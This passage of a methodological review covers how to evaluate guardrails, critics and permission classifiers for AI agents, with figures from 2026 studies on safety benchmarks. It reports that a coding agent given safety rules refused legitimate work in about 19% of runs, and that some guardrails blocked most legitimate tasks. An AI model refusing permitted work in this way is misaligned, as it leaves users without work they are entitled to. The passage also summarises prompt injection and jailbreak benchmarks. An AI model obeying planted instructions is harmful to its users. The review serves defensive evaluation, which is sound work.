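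Evaluators need to record both harm and useful work for each run. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and does harm in 20 runs, the number of tasks it completes without harm could be anywhere from 40 to 60. Separate rates also don't show whether a guardrail turns harmful runs into safe, finished ones or just ends them. A combined score can hide harm too, as when SURE-Act raised an agent's overall score while critical errors became more frequent.

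Most guardrail research starts with a static test, in which the guardrail labels recorded actions and researchers compare its labels with the correct ones.

### Single actions and complete tasks

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer, on both single actions and complete tasks. For the static test, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. They saw the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, which are the same inputs the guardrail receives.

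For the live test, the researchers took 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete and turned them into 45 riskier ones. They kept each instruction and changed only the computer's contents. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers added entries from other websites to the browser history. An agent that deletes the whole history does what the user asked but also destroys unrelated data. Software checks the computer's final state for both the requested result and this kind of damage.

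The best guardrail in the static test, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly. It got all 49 actions from ordinary OSWorld runs right, but only half of the 58 actions from runs of the riskier tasks. People labelled 31 of those 58 as allowed, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have scored 53%. GPT 5.1, which was well behind overall, scored 56.9% on these 58 actions, but the sample is so small that its lead over Gemini there could easily be due to chance.

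The researchers then connected the Gemini guardrail to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the guardrail blocked an action, it told the agent why, and the agent could propose up to two alternatives before the run ended. The published results give the following counts:

| | Safe with guardrail | Unsafe with guardrail | Stopped by guardrail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without guardrail | 27 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
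| Unsafe without guardrail | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 2 | 45 |

Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guardrail changed the outcome of three tasks and prevented 2 of 17 unsafe completions. That reduction could be chance (exact test, p = 0.5), but the experiment rules out a large benefit. In a larger test of the same kind, the guardrail would probably prevent no more than about 36% of unsafe completions.

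Without the guardrail, the agent achieved the requested result in all 45 tasks but caused damage in 17 of them. With the guardrail, it achieved the result in 43. A developer who counted only completed tasks would wrongly conclude that the guardrail only hindered the agent.

The researchers built every task around a hazard, so the 37.8% is not a rate for everyday use. Their guardrail also received only one screen at a time, with no record of earlier steps, while some of the damage depended on files or settings elsewhere on the computer. A guardrail that could inspect those might do better.

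Scores can also fail to carry over from one static test to another. DeAction, a guardrail from another group, reportedly reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers introduced with it. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran it with the same underlying model on their own set of actions, where its accuracy was 58% and it identified only 21% of the unsafe actions.

### Whether the ranking holds

A developer choosing between guardrails may care less about exact scores than about whether the static test ranks them correctly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the data to check this in *StepGuard*. They trained StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model that checks each tool call before it runs, and compared it with other guardrails on recorded steps and in live runs. The live agent was always Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

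The recorded steps come from TS-Bench, which Mou, Xue and colleagues built from runs on several safety benchmarks (*ToolSafe*, 2026). One of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in the emails, web pages or files it reads, an attack called prompt injection. AgentDyn tests the same thing on longer and less predictable tasks. In the table, "attacks" is the share of planted instructions that the agent carried out, and "useful" is the share of legitimate tasks it completed.

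| Guardrail | Accuracy on recorded AgentDojo steps | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo useful | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 65.2% | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% |

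The static test ranks the four guardrails in the same order as their results against attacks on both benchmarks. Four guardrails would fall into the predicted order by chance once in 24 times, so this is fair evidence that the static test measures something relevant. The test doesn't predict useful work, where StepGuard, which had the highest static accuracy, came third of four on AgentDojo and last on AgentDyn.

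Static accuracy did not predict which guardrail would allow the least harm on AgentHarm, where users ask directly for harmful things. TS-Guard had the best static accuracy on recorded AgentHarm steps, at 76.2%, followed by StepGuard (73.8%), Qwen3-4B (72.1%) and ShieldAgent (56.4%). In live runs, ShieldAgent allowed the least harm of the four. It did this by blocking most things, and the agent completed only 18.7% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 70.9% without a guardrail.

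Splitting static accuracy into accuracy on unsafe recorded actions and accuracy on safe ones explains the result. Zheng and colleagues report both for three of these guardrails. The harm score, which measures how much of the harmful tasks the agent carried out, was 22.8 without a guardrail.

| Guardrail | Unsafe actions caught in recordings | Harm score in use | Safe actions allowed in recordings | Legitimate AgentHarm tasks completed in use |
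|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 96.4% | 1.3 | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| TS-Guard | 74.7% | 5.4 | 94.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.2% | 14.0 | 98.9% | 67.3% |

Here each static figure correctly ranks the guardrails on the matching live outcome. With only three guardrails, this evidence is only suggestive, but the result is expected because overall accuracy combines two kinds of error that affect different outcomes.

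Guardrails that score similarly in a static test can also differ more in use. Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of StepGuard, one of which gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was getting wrong more often at that point in training. The weighted version was 0.7 points more accurate in the static test. In live runs, the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks was 5.4 points higher with the weighted version on AgentDojo and 6.7 points higher on AgentDyn, while attacks succeeded 0.3 points more often on each.

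Even the share of unsafe actions caught depends on more than the guardrail. In Mou and colleagues' static test, ShieldAgent caught 97% of the unsafe AgentDojo steps. When they connected it to a live agent based on GPT-4o, the rate of successful attacks fell from 56.2% to 1.4%. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the same guardrail on the same benchmark reduced the rate only from 25.1% to 18.1%. The two groups used different agents and sent different messages after a block, so the cause is uncertain. Possibly the static test's recordings came from older agents, including GPT-4o, and the unsafe calls of Zheng and colleagues' newer agent look different.

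A guardrail with fewer missed detections can also allow more actual harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated household robots with dangerous instructions, worded to get past the controlling model's safety training. Without a guardrail, 48% of runs ended in the intended hazard. With a guardrail called RoboGuard, which never intervened in 82% of runs, only 24% ended in the hazard. EMBGuard, when it checked the robot's plan together with the camera image, missed fewer runs (66%), but more ended in the hazard (31%). RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of runs, while hazards fell by 24 percentage points, so its interventions can't account for the whole drop. Some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

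### Ending the run or giving feedback

Mou and colleagues compared two interventions using the same guardrail, TS-Guard. One ends the run when a tool call is unsafe. The other lets the agent continue after showing it the guardrail's output, including its reasoning and whether the call seems linked to an attack. They tested both interventions with two agents on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions. In ASB, these instructions arrive either in the user's request or through a tool.

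The first figure in each cell is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of useful tasks completed.

| Agent and test | No guardrail | End the run | Give feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3% / 12.5% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 6.8% / 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
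| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.3% / 18.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 7.3% / 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

Ending the run reduced useful work in all six comparisons. With feedback, the agents completed at least as much useful work as they did without a guardrail. Compared with ending the run, feedback increased useful work by 2 to 26 points and successful attacks by 0.2 to 1.5 points. A static test would give TS-Guard the same score whether it ended the run or gave feedback.

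The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ending runs. The version that ends them also had a separate filter on the text the agent reads, and that filter may have stopped some runs by itself. Both agents are also old models now, and a stronger one might use feedback better or need less of it.

The content of the feedback affected harm as well as usefulness. On the indirect ASB attacks, Qwen2.5-14B followed 7.0% of the planted instructions when it received TS-Guard's full output and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues add the feedback to the agent's context and acknowledge that agents don't always take it into account. A bare rating is probably easier to misread because it doesn't show which instructions were planted.

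A guardrail that flags too many safe steps can lower an agent's task completion even when it gives the agent feedback. With feedback from ShieldAgent on AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B completed 26.4% of the useful tasks, compared with 42.6% on its own. In the static test, ShieldAgent classified only 61% of AgentDojo steps correctly, mostly because it flagged safe ones.

### Runs that become safer and less useful

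A guardrail can prevent harm and reduce useful work in the same run, which makes the results easy to miscount. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports enough detail to show how. AgentGuard adds written rules to a coding agent's instructions, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it, and intercepts nothing. Dai and Wang derived 15 of these rules from 461 recorded failures.

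In a test of the rules, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 did each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task had several legitimate steps and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist. With the rules, the share of runs with at least one improper action fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share in which the agent finished all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, with a 95% interval for the change from −17 to +3 points. The agent refused legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them.

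Three reviewers then judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them. Dai and Wang summarise the result as 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, and also mention 55 runs that lost useful work. These numbers overlap, which is easier to see when safety and useful work have separate directions in a table:

| | No useful work lost | Useful work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
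| Safer | 100 | 29 | 129 |
| No change in safety | 139 | 25 | 164 |
| Less safe | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 245 | 55 | 300 |

The 129 gains are the whole top row, including 29 runs that became safer but lost useful work. The 32 adverse effects are the 25, 6 and 1 in the lower rows, so they exclude those 29 runs. The 55 are the whole middle column, which includes the 29. 61 runs (29 + 25 + 6 + 1) got worse in at least one way, almost twice the 32 listed as adverse.

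A developer can compare the row totals with the column totals without double counting. On balance, 122 runs became safer (129 − 7) and 55 lost useful work. The rules are worthwhile unless losing some useful work in a run is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an improper action.

The net safety gain of 122 fits the direct comparison, in which 127 fewer runs had an improper action. The figures for lost work differ more, since reviewers saw work lost in 55 runs but only 21 fewer runs finished all their legitimate work. Some of the 55 would probably have left something unfinished without the rules, and the rules may have helped the agent finish more in other runs. The reviewers' categories don't record useful work gained, so they may overstate the net loss of work under the rules.

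Other features of the experiment probably favour the rules. The reviewers could tell which runs had used them. All 100 tasks contained a planted problem of a kind the rules address, whereas most real tasks contain none, so the rules can't help with them. The experiment doesn't show how often the agent would refuse legitimate work on ordinary tasks, which could decide whether the rules are worth having in everyday use.

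### Comparing recorded runs with live ones

Published comparisons sometimes mix the two testing methods. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that predicts the state a tool call will lead to. It blocks the call if that state looks unsafe, and it hides tools that could cause harm at the next step.

One of their benchmarks is ToolEmu, with 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and an agent may do damage by misunderstanding a vague request. They ran SafeMCP and a rival, RL-Guard, live on ToolEmu, but scored the other guardrails on recordings of the unguarded agent. On AgentHarm, they ran every guardrail live. The table shows part of the results with GPT-4o as the agent. AgentHarm scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the harmful and legitimate tasks the agent carried out.

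| Guardrail | ToolEmu method | ToolEmu unsafe | ToolEmu useful | AgentHarm harm | AgentHarm useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Recorded | 59% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| AgentMonitor | Recorded | 19% | 22% | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| RL-Guard | Live | 11% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SafeMCP | Live | 1% | 22% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The researchers justify the mixed method with the replay argument, which is sound for guardrails that only stop runs. But under replay, AgentMonitor had to end every run in which it raised an alarm, while SafeMCP could steer the agent towards another tool. Mou and colleagues' results show how much that difference can affect the useful work an agent completes. The ToolEmu columns therefore compare combinations of a guardrail and an intervention policy, and AgentMonitor might have done better if it had been able to give feedback. The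 researchers also removed RL-Guard's hints to the agent about what to reconsider, so the only competing guardrail they ran live lacked part of its design.

The share of unsafe runs is one point higher with Llama Guard 3 than without a guardrail. If both rows used the same recordings, adding the guardrail could not have raised that share, which suggests that the recordings or their labels differed slightly. SafeMCP's safety lead over AgentMonitor, 18 points or about 26 tasks, is far too large to be explained by such noise.

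The live AgentHarm results are easier to compare, but no guardrail was clearly best. Llama Guard 3 did not improve safety on ToolEmu but almost eliminated harm on AgentHarm, probably because it was built to recognise harmful content and ToolEmu's accidents begin with innocent requests. On AgentHarm, it allowed 0.15 less harm per harmful request than SafeMCP, but also 0.16 less useful work per legitimate request.

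Which guardrail is better depends on how common harmful requests are. AgentHarm has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the two guardrails score nearly the same if harm and useful work count equally. If only 1 request in 100 is harmful, Llama Guard 3 prevents an extra 0.15 units of harm per 100 requests and loses about 15.8 units of useful work. It is then the better choice only if preventing one unit of harm is worth more than about 106 units of useful work. That is unlikely for a shop's customer service agent but may be true for an agent that can transfer large sums of money.

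### Permission checks in coding agents

Rare harm has a similar effect on permission classifiers, which decide whether a coding agent may run a command without the user's approval. Suppose an agent tries to run 200 commands per session, 1 in 1,000 commands is unsafe, and the classifier blocks 90% of unsafe commands and 1% of safe ones. Over 100 sessions, it blocks 18 of the 20 unsafe commands and about 200 safe ones. About 92% of the commands it blocks are safe, even though both error rates look good.

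How much harm those denials do depends on what happens next. If each one goes to the user, the user gets about two requests per session, nearly all of them about harmless commands, and may start approving them without reading. If the user wrongly approves half of the 18 unsafe commands the classifier denied, 11 of the 20 run, and the share of unsafe commands blocked falls from 90% to 45%. If the agent has to find another way instead, the user isn't interrupted, but the outcome depends on what the agent tries and whether the classifier judges that correctly. A developer could also involve the user only after several denials in a row.

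To judge the whole system, a developer would need to know the classifier's error rates and also how often the agent finishes its task after a denial, how often the system asks the user, and how many unsafe commands the user approves. None of the experiments described here measured these in a deployed coding agent. Dai and Wang used Claude Code but kept its permissions the same with and without their rules.

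## Which controls and how many runs a fair comparison needs

A developer can run complete tasks with and without a critic and still reach the wrong conclusion. An agent's results vary between runs, interruptions at random moments might work as well as the critic's, and a test on 50 tasks can easily make a small loss look like a gain. A protocol that guards against these mistakes has five steps:

1. Freeze the agent, the critic, the threshold and the intervention, including the wording of any message.
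2. Write down which outcomes and costs will decide the question, and the smallest gain that would justify the critic.
3. Run the same tasks in every arm (each version under comparison is an arm).
4. Report recoveries and disruptions separately, next to the same counts for two runs of the unmodified agent.
5. Repeat the comparison whenever the agent's model, the critic or the intervention changes.

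### What to settle before the first run

The choice of outcome measure can matter more than the number of runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored the same recorded runs in several ways. One method looked for words from a reference text in the agent's answer. Another checked which tool calls the agent made and whether its answer matched what the tools returned. On 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash, the first method gave a success rate of 63.4% and the second gave 5.6%. The gap arose mostly because the agent described results without calling any tool.

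A poor measure can also hide an effect. In 1,085 pairs of runs, Gurram planted one wrong detail, such as the wrong city, in the agent's first tool call. The error rate rose by 22.0 percentage points when measured by the check on tool calls, but by only 2.5 points when measured by a panel of three language model judges. A developer relying on such judges could miss most of a critic's benefit or harm.

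The overhead to record includes the critic's computing, the agent's extra steps, delays, and the time of anyone who handles an escalation. The arms should also run at the same time, in mixed order. For two agents, Gurram did the comparison runs two days after the runs with a monitor, so a provider could have changed something in between.

### The noise floor

Suppose an agent solves each task with probability q, and a developer runs it twice on the same tasks with no critic in either arm. The second run doesn't depend on the first. Among tasks that failed the first time, a share q will succeed the second time. Among tasks that succeeded, a share 1 − q will fail. If the developer treats the second run as the one with a critic, the recovery and disruption rates are

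r = q and d = 1 − q.

If q is 60%, as in the earlier branching example, the disruption rate is 40% even though nothing interrupted the agent. The break-even threshold d/(r + d) equals 1 − q, which is also the agent's failure rate, so the comparison comes out exactly at break-even.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers both rates. Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is still 60%, but only 8 tasks in 100 change in each direction instead of 24, so r is 20% and d is 13%. A developer therefore has to measure the noise floor by running the unmodified agent twice, because it can't be calculated from the success rate.

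On average, this variation adds as many recoveries as disruptions, so it cancels out of the net change. It still affects both r and d, so a raw disruption rate does not measure the damage the critic causes.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, doesn't remove the noise. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero disagreed on about 15% of labels. If half of these changes were from success to failure and the agent solved about 30% of its tasks, as it did in Gurram's comparison run, the apparent disruption rate would be 25%.

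When Qwen-3-8B runs the same 100 HotpotQA tasks a second time without intervention, about 11 change from success to failure and about 11 change from failure to success. This gives a noise floor of 19% for disruption and 26% for recovery. In the run by Vasudev and colleagues with 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, the rates were 19% and 17%. Disruption was at the noise floor, so the small loss came from having fewer recoveries than a second run without intervention. With 100 tasks, that shortfall may be due to chance.

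Vasudev and colleagues also ran a test in which they expected intervention to bring no benefit. Qwen-3-8B wrote a single patch for each of 30 software bugs, without tools or debugging, in each of three runs. It succeeded in 9 of 90 attempts without intervention, 9 with a warning and 7 with rollback. Their reason for expecting no benefit was that the recovery rate should be close to zero when each attempt is independent. By the calculation above, however, independent attempts can recover failures, but they lose just as many successes.

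To find out which tasks the critic disrupts, a developer has to run each task several times with and without it. If the agent solves a task in ten out of ten runs alone but only three out of ten with the critic, the critic is disrupting that task. A single success without the critic and a single failure with it could be due to either disruption or chance.

### The control arms

Each control arm answers a different question about the critic:

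| Control arm | What comparing it with the critic isolates |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | The net effect of switching the critic on |
| Unmodified agent, run a second time | How much of r and d is ordinary variation |
| Random intervention, as often as the critic | Whether the critic picks better moments than chance |
| Fixed schedule, such as every fifth step | Whether a rule that needs no critic would do as well |
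| Post-hoc selection with the same compute | Whether the extra compute would be better spent on whole runs |

The second baseline arm often needs no extra runs, because a developer who already repeats the baseline with several random seeds can compare those runs with each other.

The random arm shows how much of an apparent benefit comes from how well the critic chooses when to intervene. Gurram tested a simple monitor that withheld GPT-4o-mini's answer when it detected tool errors or unsupported numbers. Over 600 tasks, the share of tasks that got a wrong answer, as scored by word matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding as many at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from choosing which answers to withhold.

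Even that advantage disappeared under the stricter check on tool calls. The monitor withheld 186 answers on tasks where this check was possible. The unmonitored agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 or so errors expected in a random choice of 186 tasks. Random variation between the two sets of runs may explain part of the shortfall.

For a critic that interrupts a run, the random arm should match the timing of interventions as well as their number. Otherwise, a critic that mostly fires at the first step differs from the random arm both in when it intervenes and in whether its interventions respond to the agent's behavior. One solution is to intervene in each run at the steps where the critic raised alarms on a different, randomly chosen task. The interventions then come as early and as often as the critic's, but don't depend on what the agent is doing.

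The selection arm needs the same compute budget as the critic arm. If the critic increases the compute per task by half, the developer can run half of the tasks a second time and choose between the two results. The critic built by Sun and colleagues made runs about ten times as long, so a fair selection arm would get roughly ten runs per task. A real critic should choose among the runs, because perfect choices would only show the upper limit of what selection can achieve.

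### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on, and their own pilot on ALFWorld correctly predicted a gain. They publish its rates but not the counts behind them. A success rate of 10.7% is impossible with a single run of 50 tasks, because it would mean 5.35 successes. Three runs of each task, or 150 pairs of runs, fit all the published figures:

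| Published figure | Reconstructed counts |
|---|---|
| Success without critic, 10.7% | 16 of 150 |
| Variation between runs, ±1.9% | 4, 6 and 6 successes in 50 |
| Recovery rate, about 12% | 16 of 134 failures |
| Disruption rate, about 56% | 9 of 16 successes |
| Gain with rollback, 4.7 points | (16 − 9)/150 |

This is a reconstruction, and the paper's appendix neither confirms nor contradicts it. If it is right, the evidence for a gain was weak. An exact McNemar test on 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions gives a p-value of 0.23. The 95% interval for the disruption rate is wide, from about 30% to 80%, because the rate is based on only 16 successes. The interval for the gain runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 11. These calculations treat the 150 pairs as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

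The pilot's rates also look much like noise. If all tasks were equally hard, two independent runs of an agent that solves 10.7% of them would give a recovery rate of 11%, close to the pilot's 12%, and a disruption rate of 89%. ALFWorld tasks vary in difficulty, so the disruption rate from noise alone is lower than 89%, and it could be above or below the pilot's 56%. The researchers could have measured it from the three runs they already had without the critic.

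A pilot of this size has a fair chance of getting the direction of a small effect wrong. If the true gain is 2.1 points, as in the full evaluation with rollback, 150 independent pairs would show a gain about 75% of the time and a loss or no change otherwise. With only one run per task, the pilot would show a gain about 64% of the time.

A pilot with a single run of 50 tasks in each arm is much better at detecting severe harm than a small gain. If a critic rescued 4 tasks in 100 and disrupted 30, roughly the damage measured for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the pilot would give a significant result more than nine times in ten. It can therefore help rule out a very harmful critic, but it can't justify switching on one that gains a few points.

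### How many tasks to run

The number of tasks depends on the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ, and on D, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two arms in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × D/Δ²

tasks, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. In the Qwen-3-8B example on HotpotQA, 18 of 100 outcomes changed, so D was 18%.

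| True gain | D = 10% | D = 18% | D = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,570 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 310 | 570 | 790 |
| 10 points | 80 | 140 | 200 |

Detecting a 3-point gain therefore takes around 1,600 tasks in each arm, not 50. If the two arms used different tasks and success rates were near 50%, it would take about 4,400 in each. With D at 18%, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 7 points for the HotpotQA experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, even if all 300 pairs count as independent. Their own estimate is 5 points.

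Detecting a change in rare harms also requires many runs. If an agent makes a critical error in 4% of runs and a guardrail halves this rate, a developer needs about 1,140 runs in each arm to detect the improvement in an unpaired comparison.

Few benchmarks have 1,600 tasks, so developers repeat the ones they have. Repeats reduce the noise between runs, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the critic would do on other tasks. Suppose the critic's true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. Of the D of 0.18, 0.04 then comes from differences between tasks and the remaining 0.14 from ordinary variation between runs. With K pairs of runs per task, the developer needs about 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.14/K)/Δ² tasks. For a 3-point gain:

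| Pairs of runs per task | Tasks | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 3 | 760 | 2,270 |
| 10 | 470 | 4,710 |

The comparison needs at least about 350 tasks, however many times each one is repeated. Under these assumptions, the 114 retail tasks in τ-bench could show a 3-point gain on those tasks, but not on retail tasks in general.

### Related tasks and repeated tests

The formula treats tasks as unrelated, but many benchmarks contain families of similar tasks, and a critic that fails on one cancellation task will probably fail on the next. If each family has m tasks and the critic's effects within a family have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tasks per family and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, which raises the requirement from 1,570 tasks to about 4,400. The analysis also has to account for the clustering,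 usually by resampling whole families, as in the study of SURE-Act.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured what happens when an analyst ignores such clusters. They ran A/A tests on logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users and 8,537 turns, splitting the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and comparing the halves on seven measures, including failures and response time. Both halves used the same agent, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

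Treating every turn as independent produced a false alarm on at least one measure in 98% of the splits. Seven unrelated measures on truly independent turns would produce one in about 28% of splits, so most of the problem came from a few heavy users whose turns resembled one another. Treating each user as one unit and using half of the splits to set stricter thresholds reduced the rate to 4.5% in the other half.

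Trying several versions of a critic creates a similar problem even if every test is sound. In the threshold experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, the best of six thresholds had a 54% success rate, about 4 points above their average. Given the variation between runs estimated earlier, the best of six equally good thresholds would also score about 4 points above average by chance. A developer should therefore choose the threshold on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another.

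A rule that accepts any net gain can let through many useless changes. In *SkillCycle*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested ten proposed changes to an agent's written guidance while keeping the agent frozen. They accepted a change if it rescued more runs than it disrupted and caused no net loss in any family of tasks. Two changes passed, one with 7 rescues and 5 disruptions (p = 0.77 by the exact test) and the other with 7 rescues and 3 disruptions (p = 0.34). Nine of the ten changes concerned a single family, and if none of the nine had any effect, three or four would still pass by chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't a significance test.

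The Holm correction limits the chance of getting even one false positive across a set of tests. With four tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to choose repairs for failed agent runs, applies the correction within groups of tests specified in advance. A developer who writes down one main comparison before starting, such as the critic against no intervention, doesn't need to correct that comparison for the other tests.

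### After a model change

A new agent model changes p, r and d together and may write tool calls the critic has never encountered, so results from the old model are a poor guide. In *Repairs for Whom?*, choosing repairs for 30 failed ALFWorld runs by testing them on the deployed model gave a net gain 0.29 higher than testing them on a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

A critic's advice may also stop helping much once the agent has been trained further. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with written guidance when they trained a small agent on ALFWorld in several rounds, partly so that it would learn to do without that guidance. The guidance raised the agent's success rate by 6.2 points after the third round, but by only 1.2 after the fourth.

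The developer doesn't have to repeat every arm after each update. A small paired test can catch severe harm early, and the full comparison can follow if the critic passes.

### Moving to live use

Benchmark tasks differ from what customers ask, so the developer still has to test the critic in use. The safest first step is silent scoring, in which the critic reads live runs and the software records when it would have intervened but doesn't intervene. This shows how many runs would trigger an alarm, how much the critic costs and whether it slows the agent. If the critic would interrupt 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%, the developer can correct the threshold before any customer notices. Silent scoring can't show how the agent would respond to an intervention.

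The next stage is a limited rollout. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a procedure for this in business AI systems but reports no results from it. The new version serves perhaps 10% of live traffic while the old one serves the rest. If the new version's measurements get worse, the software automatically returns all traffic to the old one.

Such a safeguard catches only fairly large problems. Ren and Ahn added artificial defects to half of their logs to see which defects their tests would detect. The tests had an 80% chance of detecting a defect only if it raised the failure rate by at least 3.2 points from a base of 3.6%, nearly doubling it, or increased response times by at least 46%. They haven't yet used the tests on a real release.

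To measure a critic's effect, the developer has to assign customers to it at random, not by region or by whether they are new. Live comparisons also need more runs than benchmark tests, because a real customer can't have the same conversation twice. Suppose a shop's agent succeeds in 60% of conversations and the critic changes this by 3 points:

| Share of customers with critic | Conversations with critic | Conversations in total |
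|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,330 | 23,300 |
| 50% | 4,190 | 8,370 |

A small rollout exposes fewer customers to a possibly harmful critic but needs almost three times as much traffic to reach an answer. The developer should also decide in advance when to analyse the results. Checking them ten times during the test and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

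*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised live trial of agents. On 100 shopping sites, from May to September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned visitors to a specialised sales agent, an agent based on a leading general model, or no agent. At 20 of the sites, some visitors chatted with human staff instead. Returning visitors always got the same version. In the two months before the trial, the sites ran only the measuring software, and an A/A test of the assignment and logging passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

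Arena, which ranks AI models by how they perform for the public, randomises by session instead. The method it published in June 2026 for its Agent Arena leaderboard treats an agent as a set of components and draws each component at random for every session. The average outcome with a given component, compared with the average over a baseline mix, estimates that component's effect. In one week, people used the system for 160,480 tasks. The first leaderboard compared only the main language models, but the same design could test a critic by switching it on in a random half of sessions. (Arena revised its measures in November 2026.)

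Randomly assigning whole sessions to run with or without the critic measures the value of the complete policy. Randomising at each decision, as Sawarni and colleagues do, can then show which interventions produce that value. If customers return often, assigning customers instead of sessions prevents their experience with the critic from affecting later sessions without it.

A shop's database doesn't record whether each customer got the right result, so live trials depend on indirect signs of success, some of which can mislead. Ren and Ahn found that 79% of users came back within a week after a failure, often to repeat the request, compared with 60% after a success. A developer who counted return visits as satisfaction would therefore give a critic a higher score for causing failures.

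Measures that apply only after something has gone wrong cause a different problem. One of the five measures in Arena's first leaderboard is the number of commands an agent needs to recover from an error. Suppose that, without a critic, 60 sessions have an easy error that takes one command to fix and 40 have a hard one that takes five, for an average of 2.6. If a critic prevents 50 of the easy errors and changes nothing else, the average rises to 4.2, and the critic seems to have slowed recovery. Counting the commands used to fix errors across all sessions avoids this, since the total falls from 260 to 210.
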